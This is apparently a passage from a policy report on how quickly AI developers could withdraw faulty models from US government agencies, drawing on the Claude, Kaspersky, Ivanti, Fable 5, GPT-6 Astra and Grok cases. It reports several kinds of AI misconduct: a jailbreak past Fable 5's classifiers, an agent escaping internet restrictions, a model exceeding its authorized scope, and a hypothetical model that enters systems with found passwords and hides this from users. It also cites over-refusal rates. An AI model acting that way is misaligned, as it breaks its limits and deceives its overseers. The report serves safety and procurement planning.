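Seven months is also a poor estimate of how quickly the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude. Hegseth allowed six months, and officials took longer than that. Given only a week, they might have switched Claude off in that time and accepted the consequences.

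The case is better evidence of how long it takes to restore a capability after a model is removed. The department would have had to approve another model, reconnect the software and retrain its users no matter who ordered the removal. This would probably be faster now, because the Pentagon has agreements to use several companies' models on classified systems.

Officials' willingness to wait is harder to interpret. Davies's March memo warned that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in Claude, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", but allowed 180 days to remove it. If officials believed the warning, they must have thought that losing Claude suddenly during a war would be worse, and they might well ask a developer to leave a faulty model running for the same reason. However, Lin found that the department's stated reasons were probably a pretext. If she was right, officials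 never thought Claude was dangerous, and their willingness to wait is weak evidence of how they would respond to a real fault.

A safety-driven withdrawal might also avoid the litigation. Courts reversed part of the removal in April, and contractors spent months unsure whether the removal would last. If the developer and the Pentagon agreed that the model had a fault, neither would have much reason to sue.

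### How agencies removed Kaspersky and Ivanti products

The government has removed other software on a stricter timetable. On 13 September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop using products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because it feared that the Russian government could use them to get into federal networks. Binding Operational Directive 17-01 gave agencies 30 days to find the software, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to start removing it. In January 2024, attackers were breaking into agencies' networks through flaws in devices made by Ivanti, which staff used to connect from outside the office. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, first told agencies to apply temporary protections under Emergency Directive 24-01, then on 31 January ordered them to disconnect the devices within about 48 hours.

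| Removal | Deadline | What is known about compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, 2017 | 90 days to start removing it; Congress banned it completely from 1 October 2018 | By mid-November 2017, 96 of 102 agencies had reported on their searches, and about 15% had found some of the software |
| Ivanti, 2024 | Temporary protections by 22 January; disconnection by 2 February | Agencies had to report to CISA by 5 February |
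| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | 27 August, then 2 September, then 29 September | The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had finished |

Kaspersky's removal was better organised than Claude's but not obviously quicker. Agencies searched for the software before planning its removal, and the department told Congress how many had reported. Antivirus programs are also fairly easy to replace, since competing products do much the same job. Even so, the full ban took effect more than a year after the directive. In May 2018, the Daily Beast reported that officials were struggling to remove Kaspersky code that other companies had built into network equipment. Contractors searching for Claude in 2026 had much the same problem.

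The Ivanti order is closer to a safety-driven withdrawal because the product itself was dangerous. CISA told agencies to disconnect the devices without waiting for them to find a replacement. It then explained how to restore them, which included wiping and rebuilding each device, installing the corrected software and replacing its passwords and keys. An agency could lose its usual remote access for a few days and then get back a safer version of the same product. A developer that replaced a faulty model with a corrected version would be asking for something similar.

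CISA later disclosed that an intruder had reached one of its own Ivanti devices between 23 and 26 January, just after the first deadline. The intrusion shows why the agency preferred disconnecting devices to relying on temporary protections.

Directives of this kind do not apply to the Pentagon or to national security systems, so neither tested how fast a military user could give up a product it relied on. Both also covered software whose job was easy to describe. An agency that had rebuilt an Ivanti device could check within minutes whether staff could log in again, but an analyst with a new language model might need weeks to find out which of its summaries to trust.

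## Have safety problems led developers to withdraw models from government users?

No AI developer appears to have withdrawn a released model from US government users because the developer itself judged the model too dangerous. The nearest case was in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after releasing them, but it did so because the Commerce Department had restricted who could use them. OpenAI delayed or held back several models, and xAI limited some features of Grok after two scandals. In most of these cases, government customers kept their existing access, and some got more powerful tools than the public did.

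### Who suspended Fable 5, and why

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that could help an attacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April to let selected organizations use its strongest models to find and fix weaknesses.

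On 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a government order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its other models kept running.

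The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their method led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said its unwillingness to address the government's concerns had damaged trust.

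In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company later tested older and weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. If those results are right, the suspension deprived attackers of very little, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome.

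The government also had reasons to be cautious. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, so a way past one filter might have been the first of several. Officials had to decide before anyone knew how extensive the problem was.

Anthropic fixed the problem without replacing the model. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters.

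The Commerce Department therefore decided to impose a restriction, and Anthropic decided how far the shutdown would extend. The order did not stop Anthropic from serving American users, so an agency could have argued that the order did not excuse cutting off federal staff. Anthropic could have replied that it had no way to separate them from its other customers in 90 minutes. That reply would be weaker for a dedicated government service whose users had already proved their identity.

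### What happened to federal users of the two models

The clearest losses were at the National Security Agency (NSA), which Anthropic staff had been helping to use Mythos. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some analysts learned on 19 June, a week after the order, that they would lose the model. The agency's red teams, which attack its own systems to find weak points, had received access through Project Glasswing and lost it as well. One source said the NSA might still use earlier versions under prior arrangements.

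Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later said Warner had misunderstood, and that the director had been describing authorized tests. On either account, the NSA was using the model to find weaknesses in its own networks. Losing Mythos would have slowed that work, even if staff could go back to an older version.

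The older version, Mythos Preview, remained available in some places during the shutdown. The cybersecurity agency CISA had gained full access to it shortly before the order but had no clear guidance from the White House on using it, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The companies Cisco and Dragos confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview during the suspension. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, Enisa, had been about to join Glasswing but learned that it could not.

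Anthropic restored Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but did not say whether the NSA was among them.

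No agency has reported a serious disruption from losing Fable 5. The model had been public for only three days, so few officials could have built work around it, and Claude Opus 4.8 was still available. In September, Anthropic expanded federal access by adding Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government, and its public-sector head, Teresa Carlson, said Mythos and Opus would become available in classified environments, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

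### OpenAI held back models from the public

OpenAI's restrictions in 2026 mostly favored government users. In late June, at the administration's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners. Fortune (2026) noted that capability concerns had kept a leading developer's best model from general release for the second time in a month. Agencies had the models by early August, and OpenAI did not withdraw them even though one had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

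OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's definition of that level for hacking includes the ability to create working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. The company slowed Astra's development and told the administration that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later it gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 with fewer restrictions on cyber work.

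When Astra was ready, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the full cyber functions only to a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government. Other customers got a version that refused more requests. In one test it refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI acknowledged that it might refuse some legitimate requests. An official using this version for security work might therefore have found a more capable model less helpful.

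Government users also gained in other ways. OpenAI's new OneGov deal, announced on 10 September, came with more support for public-sector cyber defenders. On 5 November the company launched GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

OpenAI's September pause probably applied to newer internal models rather than the public Astra, and no government customer has reported losing service. After an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions on 20 September, the company said it would pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported that month. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause could have covered customers who let Astra browse the web or run code. But on 29 September, OpenAI updated Astra's safety documentation to describe "dots", always-on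 agents powered by Astra (OpenAI, 2026). The company would hardly have introduced them if the pause had stopped the public Astra from using tools.

Agencies did not lose a model when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra either, because it was not yet on sale. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the Hugging Face attack.

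A developer can stop a model much more easily before release, when no contract requires it to supply the model and no office has to redo its work with a substitute.

### Grok's two scandals and the government's response

xAI's case is different because the problems were public and embarrassing but had little to do with hacking. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X, the social network owned by xAI. The company temporarily stopped the chatbot's text replies there and later blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours. Six days after the posts, the Defense Department announced its agreement with xAI.

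Wired reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration (GSA) had planned to offer Grok to agencies but dropped xAI after Grok's antisemitic posts. Later that month, Wired published an internal email telling staff that, on the White House's instructions, Grok had to go back on the GSA Schedule as soon as possible. GSA announced its OneGov deal for Grok on 25 September. It seems that a safety incident delayed a federal purchase by about two months and that political officials then overrode the delay.

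The second scandal began in late December 2025, when users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them look undressed. xAI first limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers and then, in mid-January, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. This was a partial withdrawal on safety grounds, but of a consumer feature that no agency is known to have needed.

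On 12 January 2026, while regulators in several countries were opening investigations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join the GenAI.mil portal later that month. It did not arrive until 31 August. The delay more likely had a technical or administrative cause, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI had promised for the portal in February, arrived on the same day. The scandal might still explain some of the delay.

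Advocacy groups including Public Citizen asked the White House budget office in February to suspend Grok across the government. The office announced no suspension, and Grok's FedRAMP application and its use in Maven both went ahead.

The government had reasons to continue with Grok. Its staff were buying a text model for office and analytical work, while the image tool on X was a different product with different settings. xAI had also corrected both problems within weeks. The antisemitic posts are harder to dismiss, because a change in instructions had altered how the chatbot answered everyone. A similar mistake could affect an agency that relied on Grok to summarise complaints or news without the agency noticing.

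| Case | Who acted | Effect on the public | Effect on US government users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The Commerce Department ordered a restriction; Anthropic shut both models down | Lost Fable 5 for about 18 days | Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5; some users may have kept Mythos Preview |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the administration's request | Waited for general release | Gained access through ChatGPT Enterprise by August |
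| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Got limited cyber functions | Selected government testers got the full functions |
| Tool-use pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | No known loss of released products | No known loss |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Never received the model | Never received the model as customers |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | xAI restricted the bot on X; GSA delayed its purchase | Lost text replies on X for a short time | Defense agreement went ahead; civilian offer came later |
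| Grok's sexualized images, early 2026 | xAI | Lost some image functions | No known loss; access later grew |

### What the developers' safety frameworks promise

Each of the four companies has a written policy on severe risks from its models. These policies mainly cover the decision to release a model and give less detail about withdrawing one.

Anthropic used to have the most explicit commitment to withdraw unsafe models. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied until February 2026, if a released model crossed a danger threshold and Anthropic could not protect it adequately, even with interim measures, it would replace the model with one below the threshold. The policy also asked the company to set criteria for sharing reduced-safeguard versions with trusted users. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate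 safeguards, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic made a narrower promise about flaws in released models. It proposed scoring each jailbreak (a method of getting around a model's safeguards) by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that criminals were using to cripple a power grid, the company would start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity. A mitigation could be a new classifier or a shutdown, so a government customer could not tell from this promise whether it would lose the model.

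OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, so the company slowed Astra. The April 2025 version lists restricting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard. OpenAI could therefore comply with the framework by giving Astra's full functions to selected officials, without a national security exception. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite these rules after the Hugging Face attack.

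The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before Google launches a model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels. Google also reviews the safeguards after release. The framework has no separate rule for government versions.

xAI's Risk Management Framework, published in August 2025, is more direct about a shutdown. If keeping a system running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, xAI would temporarily shut it down completely until it had a more targeted response. Elsewhere in the same document, the company says it may offer Grok's full functions only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. A shutdown of the whole system would presumably reach those agencies too, though xAI does not discuss them separately in that passage.

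None of these policies gives government customers a notice period or a right to a replacement. The rules for national security users come mostly from usage policies and individual contracts, such as the terms that let the Pentagon use Claude Gov for offensive cyber operations. A developer could therefore withdraw a model from the public, leave a less restricted version with the government, and still comply with its framework.

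### Why a developer may trust the government with a dangerous model

The main reason is that the danger of misuse depends on the user. A model that can find unknown flaws in a bank's software is a serious threat if a criminal gang can rent it, but it can also help CISA warn the bank. Government agencies have vetted staff, secure networks and legal authority to do some things that would be crimes for anyone else, such as breaking into foreign computers.

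Public safeguards also hinder defenders. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, because a wide margin makes it harder for attackers to get dangerous requests through. During the July attack, Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face defend itself, so the company used an open-source Chinese model instead. A less restricted version for verified defenders avoids that problem without giving the same help to everyone.

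If criminals will soon have tools like Mythos, early access can also let an agency repair its systems first. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that advanced models could sharply change cyber threats within months.

These reasons persuaded officials who had little sympathy for Anthropic. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the White House was discussing federal use of Mythos Preview while the Pentagon was trying to exclude the company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using the model. The Pentagon itself affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

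Developers can vet government users before giving them access to a model. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April to vetted security firms, organizations and researchers, and did not initially offer it to US agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A week later, government applicants were going through the same checks as commercial ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

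### Where trusted access falls short

Vetting users does little to stop a model from misbehaving on its own. GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its authorized scope, and it could do that for an honest analyst as easily as for a criminal. The consequences might be worse inside a government network, where the model could reach more sensitive systems. A developer whose model has this kind of fault has no good reason to exempt government users from a withdrawal, unless they can confine the model more securely than the developer can.

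People outside the trusted group can also gain access to a restricted model. Unauthorized users reached Mythos through a third-party contractor, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), a monitoring entry that found no actual harm. Federal agencies depend heavily on contractors, so a promise to give a model only to "the government" may cover thousands of people at private firms.

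Developers see less of what trusted users do. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, but it cannot see requests made on a classified network. The government would have to find misuse or malfunctions itself and choose to report them, and an officer who depends on the model might be reluctant to send evidence that could lead to its removal.

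Governments can misuse these tools too. An agency that finds a software flaw may keep it secret to use for spying, which leaves everyone else exposed. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals with a hacking tool that the NSA had developed and lost. Agencies with a model that finds hundreds of flaws would have to decide more often whether to disclose them. Supporters of government access can reply that withholding the model would not stop spying, since agencies already employ skilled hackers and rival states will have similar models.

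There is also a dispute about who should decide which users to trust. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that broad access for verified defenders is better than access for a very small approved group. In June OpenAI accepted a process in which the government was "approving access customer by customer", as its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees. According to Cyber Security News, the company said that this should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. OpenAI sells cyber products and gains from a larger market, but its objection is reasonable because such a process makes the government both a customer and the judge of which other customers may buy. Enisa's exclusion shows that friendly foreign agencies can be denied access.

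Trusted access could also make a later withdrawal harder. Suppose the NSA spent six months using Mythos to test its networks, and Anthropic then found that the model sometimes left hidden changes in the systems it examined. Since the model was never public, Anthropic would be withdrawing it mainly from the agencies and infrastructure companies it had chosen for their importance. They would have the strongest reasons to ask for more time, and a public model with ordinary safeguards would refuse much of the work they had been using Mythos for.

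## How fast could a model be pulled from each kind of government customer, and what would speed it up?

A developer could probably withdraw a model from a civilian agency's subscription within an hour, and from a reseller's government cloud within a day or two. It could withdraw the model from a Defense Department team that quickly only if the department cooperated. On a classified network, it could do little more than send a warning.

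Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026, a developer's safety team confirms a serious fault in a model it released in October. When working as a computer agent, the model sometimes uses passwords it finds to enter systems outside its task, and it leaves this out of its report to the user. It did so in 4 of every 1,000 test runs, while the previous version never did it in the same tests. The developer knows of no customer who has suffered an intrusion, but it wants the model withdrawn everywhere by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

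An agency that gave the model 500 of these tasks a day could expect about two intrusions a day, or six over the 72 hours and 60 over the 30 days' notice that GSA's AI clause normally requires. Restricting the model to vetted officials would not help, because the fault can occur even when the user is honest.

### An agency with a OneGov subscription

This agency bought the model directly from the developer, which runs it on its own servers, and the contract includes GSA's clause. On Monday morning, engineers turn off the model's tools, so staff can still chat with it but it can't open files or run code. By evening, the engineers have moved the agency to the previous version and written to the contracting officer.

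That letter would permit an ordinary replacement on 6 January, so the developer can act the same day only under the clause's separate rule for emergency changes. The developer can meet the other deadlines easily. A model without tools performs worse, so the developer must report the loss of performance by 14 December. If the developer discovers that the model entered one of the agency's systems, it probably also has a security incident to report within 72 hours.

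The agency can help find out. According to MeriTalk, the clause requires "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that works in steps must also provide a summary of its recorded steps and an audit trail that administrators can retrieve. Staff could compare the trail with the list of systems that each task needed. A model that conceals its actions might leave gaps in the trail, so staff should also check the agency's own login records.

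The previous version runs on the same certified service, so the developer can switch back to it and notify FedRAMP afterwards. If the order names a service rather than a version, the legal risk is small unless the previous version has the same fault, because then the developer would have nothing to supply.

### An agency that buys through a reseller on a government cloud

In this case, the reseller holds the contract and a cloud company runs the model. On Monday, the developer calls the cloud company's security team and sends the reseller a written notice. The cloud company wants to see the test results before it cuts off other customers as well. On Tuesday, it blocks the model under FedRAMP's emergency exception and notifies FedRAMP and every agency that uses the service.

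If the removal counts as a retirement by the model's provider, the reseller has five business days, until 14 December, to pass on the developer's notice. Even if the reseller meets that deadline, the agency could get the notice six days after losing the model. An agency in this position needs a warning from the developer or the cloud company, but the developer may not know which agencies are using its model.

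According to Mondaq, an incident report filed with FedRAMP also satisfies GSA's clause if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time. But the cloud company writes that report and the reseller must give the notice, so the two would need to agree beforehand who sends the contracting officer a copy.

The agency can move to another model on the same platform if its authorization covers one, after testing that model on some past work. According to Legal 500, when a contract closes, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. A contracting officer who wants to investigate what the faulty model did should give that direction before the order ends.

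The reseller would bear most of the contractual risk of the developer's decision to withdraw the model. The developer might owe the reseller money under their private agreement, and would have annoyed a company that sells its products to many other agencies.

### A Defense Department team with a prototype agreement

Suppose a Navy logistics team uses the model under an other transaction agreement, on a commercial cloud approved for sensitive unclassified data. GSA's clause does not apply, and the agreement's terms on withdrawal are not public. On Monday, the developer would call the agreements officer, who signed for the department, and the system's authorizing official. It should also send them the test results, since they have to decide whether to believe the developer.

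If they do, the rest is quick. The team turns off the model's tools on Monday afternoon and moves to the previous version on Wednesday. If that version is not on the team's system, staff can draft and summarise on GenAI.mil, but planning software that relied on the withdrawn model would stop working.

The officials might instead ask for three more weeks because a convoy is at sea. The developer, or the cloud company at its request, could probably switch the model off anyway. That might breach the agreement, ruin the developer's chance of a production contract and, under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, support a finding that the developer is a supply-chain risk. The two sides could compromise by leaving the model running without tools, since the fault appears only when the model can act on a computer.

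### A classified network with its own copy

On this network, an integrator has installed the model inside its own software. The developer tells the integrator and the department on Monday, through staff with security clearances. The developer may not know every network that has this version, because the list could be secret.

The operators' fastest step is to cancel the model's accounts and permissions so it can't log in to other systems. They can do this within a day without changing the model itself. Removing the model and reinstalling the previous version might take three days if a copy is still stored on the network. If not, someone must bring one in and get it through a security review, which might take weeks.

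The developer faces the least contractual risk here because it has not stopped supplying anything. But it cannot confirm that anyone acted on its warning, and the model could keep entering other systems as long as the operators left it running with its permissions.

### How the four cases compare

In the table, T marks an entry that rests on the text of a rule, clause or court record, and I marks an inference.

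| | OneGov subscription | Reseller on a government cloud | Defense prototype | Classified copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear | Contracting officer (T) | Reseller, who tells the contracting officer (T); cloud company, which tells FedRAMP and the agencies (T) | Agreements officer and authorizing official (I) | Integrator and network operators (I) |
| Rule that delays removal | 30 days' notice and the duty to keep supplying (T) | The same rules, which bind the reseller (T) | Whatever the agreement says (I) | None that prevents a warning (I) |
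| Rule that allows speed | GSA's emergency rule, if it covers the fault (I) | FedRAMP's emergency exception (T), if it covers the fault (I) | None known (I) | The operators' own authority (I) |
| Who can switch it off | Developer or agency (I) | Cloud company; developer if its terms allow (I) | Cloud company or department; perhaps the developer (I) | Network operators, not the developer (T, from the Claude Gov evidence) |
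| What replaces it | Previous version (I) | Another approved model on the platform (I) | Previous version or GenAI.mil (I) | Stored earlier copy, or a long wait (I) |
| Developer's main risk | Default, if it has no substitute (I) | Claims from the reseller (I) | Supply-chain designation (I) | Harm from a model it cannot stop (I) |
| Off by Thursday? | Yes (I) | Probably (I) | If officials agree (I) | If operators act (I) |

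The table has many more inferences than rules because GSA, FedRAMP and the Pentagon wrote their rules for security incidents, new versions and ordinary retirements, not rapid withdrawals. If a developer asked an official to pull a model quickly, the official would have to make the same inferences.

### A contract right to suspend for safety

The most direct remedy is a contract term that lets a developer limit or suspend a model immediately for a serious safety reason and explain why within hours. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly recommends that developers establish with their customers in advance that restricting or shutting down a released model is allowed. For orders under GSA's clause, Mondaq has advised contractors to negotiate their own terms on model changes.

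GSA could also add the right to the clause during formal rulemaking, and FedScoop reported that the agency already accepts feedback through its website. The Pentagon could do it contract by contract. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, the department issued model contract language in October that gives a supplier 15 business days to respond to a notice about biased or untruthful outputs. That is far too slow for a dangerous fault. But the department lets its components tailor the language to each purchase, so contracting officers are already used to adjusting AI terms to the risk.

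The government's main objection is that a right to suspend a model would give the supplier leverage. In a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a company could announce a fault the night before an operation, and nobody outside the company could check the claim in time. Even without a threat, officials who knew the company could suspend the model might concede a point about price or permitted uses to avoid that risk.

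A narrow right would answer much of this objection. It could apply only if:

- the developer describes the fault as a test result that someone else can reproduce;
- it imposes the same limit on its commercial customers, unless only the government version has the fault;
- it sends its evidence to the contracting officer within 24 hours;
- it offers a named fallback model, or at least partial service;
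- the suspension ends after 14 days unless the agency or an independent evaluator agrees that the fault remains.

The condition about commercial customers would do the most to prevent bluffing. A company with annual revenue of $47 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate in May, earns about $130 million a day and would lose a good part of that if it took its main model off the market to win an argument with one customer. The exception for government versions is the weak point, because a dispute with the Pentagon would be over those versions. The department could reasonably insist that its own testers confirm any fault found only in its version.

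Officials could also object that the decision to withdraw a model belongs to them. A commander weighs risks that a company's safety team knows nothing about, and may rightly prefer a faulty model to none. This argument is strong when the danger falls on the commander's own unit, for example if the model makes mistakes in its summaries. It is weaker when the danger falls on other people, because a commander cannot accept a risk on behalf of, say, a hospital whose network the model might enter. A fair contract term could let an official sign for continued use of a faulty model on an isolated system, where it could not reach anyone else.

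### Fallback models and staged limits

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organizations have contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party AI systems. For a government office, the most useful contingency is a second model that officials have already approved and tested. Emil Michael's admission that the Pentagon should not have relied on one model supports this.

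In the invented case, the best fallback is the previous version, since users know how it behaves and it does not have the fault. An agency could ask the developer to keep each version available for six months after replacing it. This would take up some of the developer's computing capacity, and some old versions have faults of their own. If the developer finds a problem across its whole family of models, a rival's model is the better fallback. Holding both fallbacks would help most on classified networks, where a replacement takes longest to arrive.

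O'Brien, Ee and Williams also proposed measures short of removal, such as limiting particular users or abilities. Several developers' frameworks include similar steps. In the invented case, turning off tools deals with the fault in minutes and leaves most office users with a model they can still use. A government worried about continuity should prefer this to a shutdown and might accept shorter notice in return.

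Developers cannot always separate a dangerous ability so neatly. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected to GSA's March draft partly because developers build safety mechanisms into a model during training, where they are hard to isolate or disable. Harmful behavior learned in training is also hard to remove. A developer can only restrict the conditions in which it appears, and must guess whether it has found all of them. If the model in the example also gave users misleading instructions in ordinary chat, turning off its tools would not prevent that.

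### Rehearsing a withdrawal

The Pentagon already requires contractors that support its essential services to run drills. In 2024, CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents, in which companies and other agencies talked through an invented attack. Neither the drills nor the exercises were designed for a developer withdrawing its own model, but an agency could use the same format to practice for that.

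A useful drill would have the developer call on a Saturday and ask the agency to stop using a named model. The agency would measure how long it took to reach someone with authority, find every tool that used the model, and run test questions on the fallback. Legal 500 advises contractors to set up escalation procedures that distinguish incidents, violations, routine updates and material changes. The drill would also show whether the people answering the phone could tell which of these categories the call fell into.

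Officials may object that drills take time from real work and could break something. An agency could limit the disruption by switching 1% of its users to the fallback for a day, which would also reveal problems that a meeting would miss. Operators of a classified network could practise on a copy of it. The case for drills is strongest in the offices where switching is hardest, but those offices will be the most reluctant to take part.

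### Telling a government evaluator first

A developer with dozens of government customers could save time by first giving confidential notice to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that tests commercial AI models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, recommended that agencies' security chiefs consult the center when they respond to AI incidents, and notice from a developer would go beyond that recommendation.

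In the hypothetical case, the developer would send its tests to the center on Monday morning. If the center reproduced the fault by Tuesday, it could tell every agency that the model was unsafe to run with tools. The Navy team would then have a government finding to act on, and it would be hard to accuse the developer of inventing the problem. Confidentiality would also keep the details from attackers while agencies were exposed.

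The center might be unable to test a rare fault in a day, so the notice should not become a request for permission. Having to wait for an answer would leave a developer worse off than it is now. A developer might also hesitate to report a weakness to the center because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the fault made the model better at hacking, an intelligence agency might want to keep using it and ask the center to stay quiet. A written rule on who may see a notice, and for what purpose, would reduce both risks.

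### Protection from default

The government could promise not to treat a withdrawal as default if the developer had followed a rule it published before the contract began. No agency or trade association seems to have taken up this proposal, although related protections exist. The Pentagon's *Notification of Potential Safety Issues* clause, DFARS 252.246-7003, requires suppliers to report certain dangerous defects within 72 hours. A report is not an admission of responsibility, but it does not release the supplier from liability. A rule for AI models would need to cover withdrawing the model as well as reporting the problem.

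California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already gives developers part of an argument for shutting down a model. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. GSA's clause makes an exception for "applicable law", so a developer that promised a shutdown in its framework could argue that state law required it. xAI would have the best claim, because its framework comes closest to such a promise. The government could answer that a state cannot dictate how a company performs a federal contract, and would have a good chance of winning.

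Officials would reasonably worry that developers would write vague rules to protect themselves. Agencies should not protect a rule that allows withdrawal "whenever we consider it appropriate." If they protected only specific rules, developers would have a reason to write them, and agencies would know before signing what might cause them to lose a model.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

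In the European Union, a regulator can order an unwilling developer to withdraw a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

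This power would do little to help meet a 72-hour deadline. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can accept binding commitments in place of an order. The provider also has a right to be heard before being fined. These steps protect companies from hasty decisions, but a developer that wanted to remove its own model would do so long before the Commission completed them.

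An order would still help with the contract problem. A developer could show a European civilian ministry that it was obeying a public authority, and the ministry could not keep the model on the grounds that it is a government body, because the AI Act applies to public bodies. No equivalent regulator has general authority over models used by American civilian agencies. The Commerce Department used export controls in June, but these restrict who may receive a technology and are poorly suited to removing a faulty product from domestic users.

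Defense customers are different because Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a defense ministry also used a system for civilian work, that use would fall under the Act. The exclusion refers to AI "systems" and not to the general-purpose models inside them, so lawyers could argue about whether a Commission order would apply to a model that a developer had sold both to the public and to an army. Most likely, the developer would have to take the model off the European market but could leave a purely military copy running. A ministry with that copy on its own network would be in much the same position as the Pentagon. The developer would warn it about the model, and the ministry would decide whether to stop using it.
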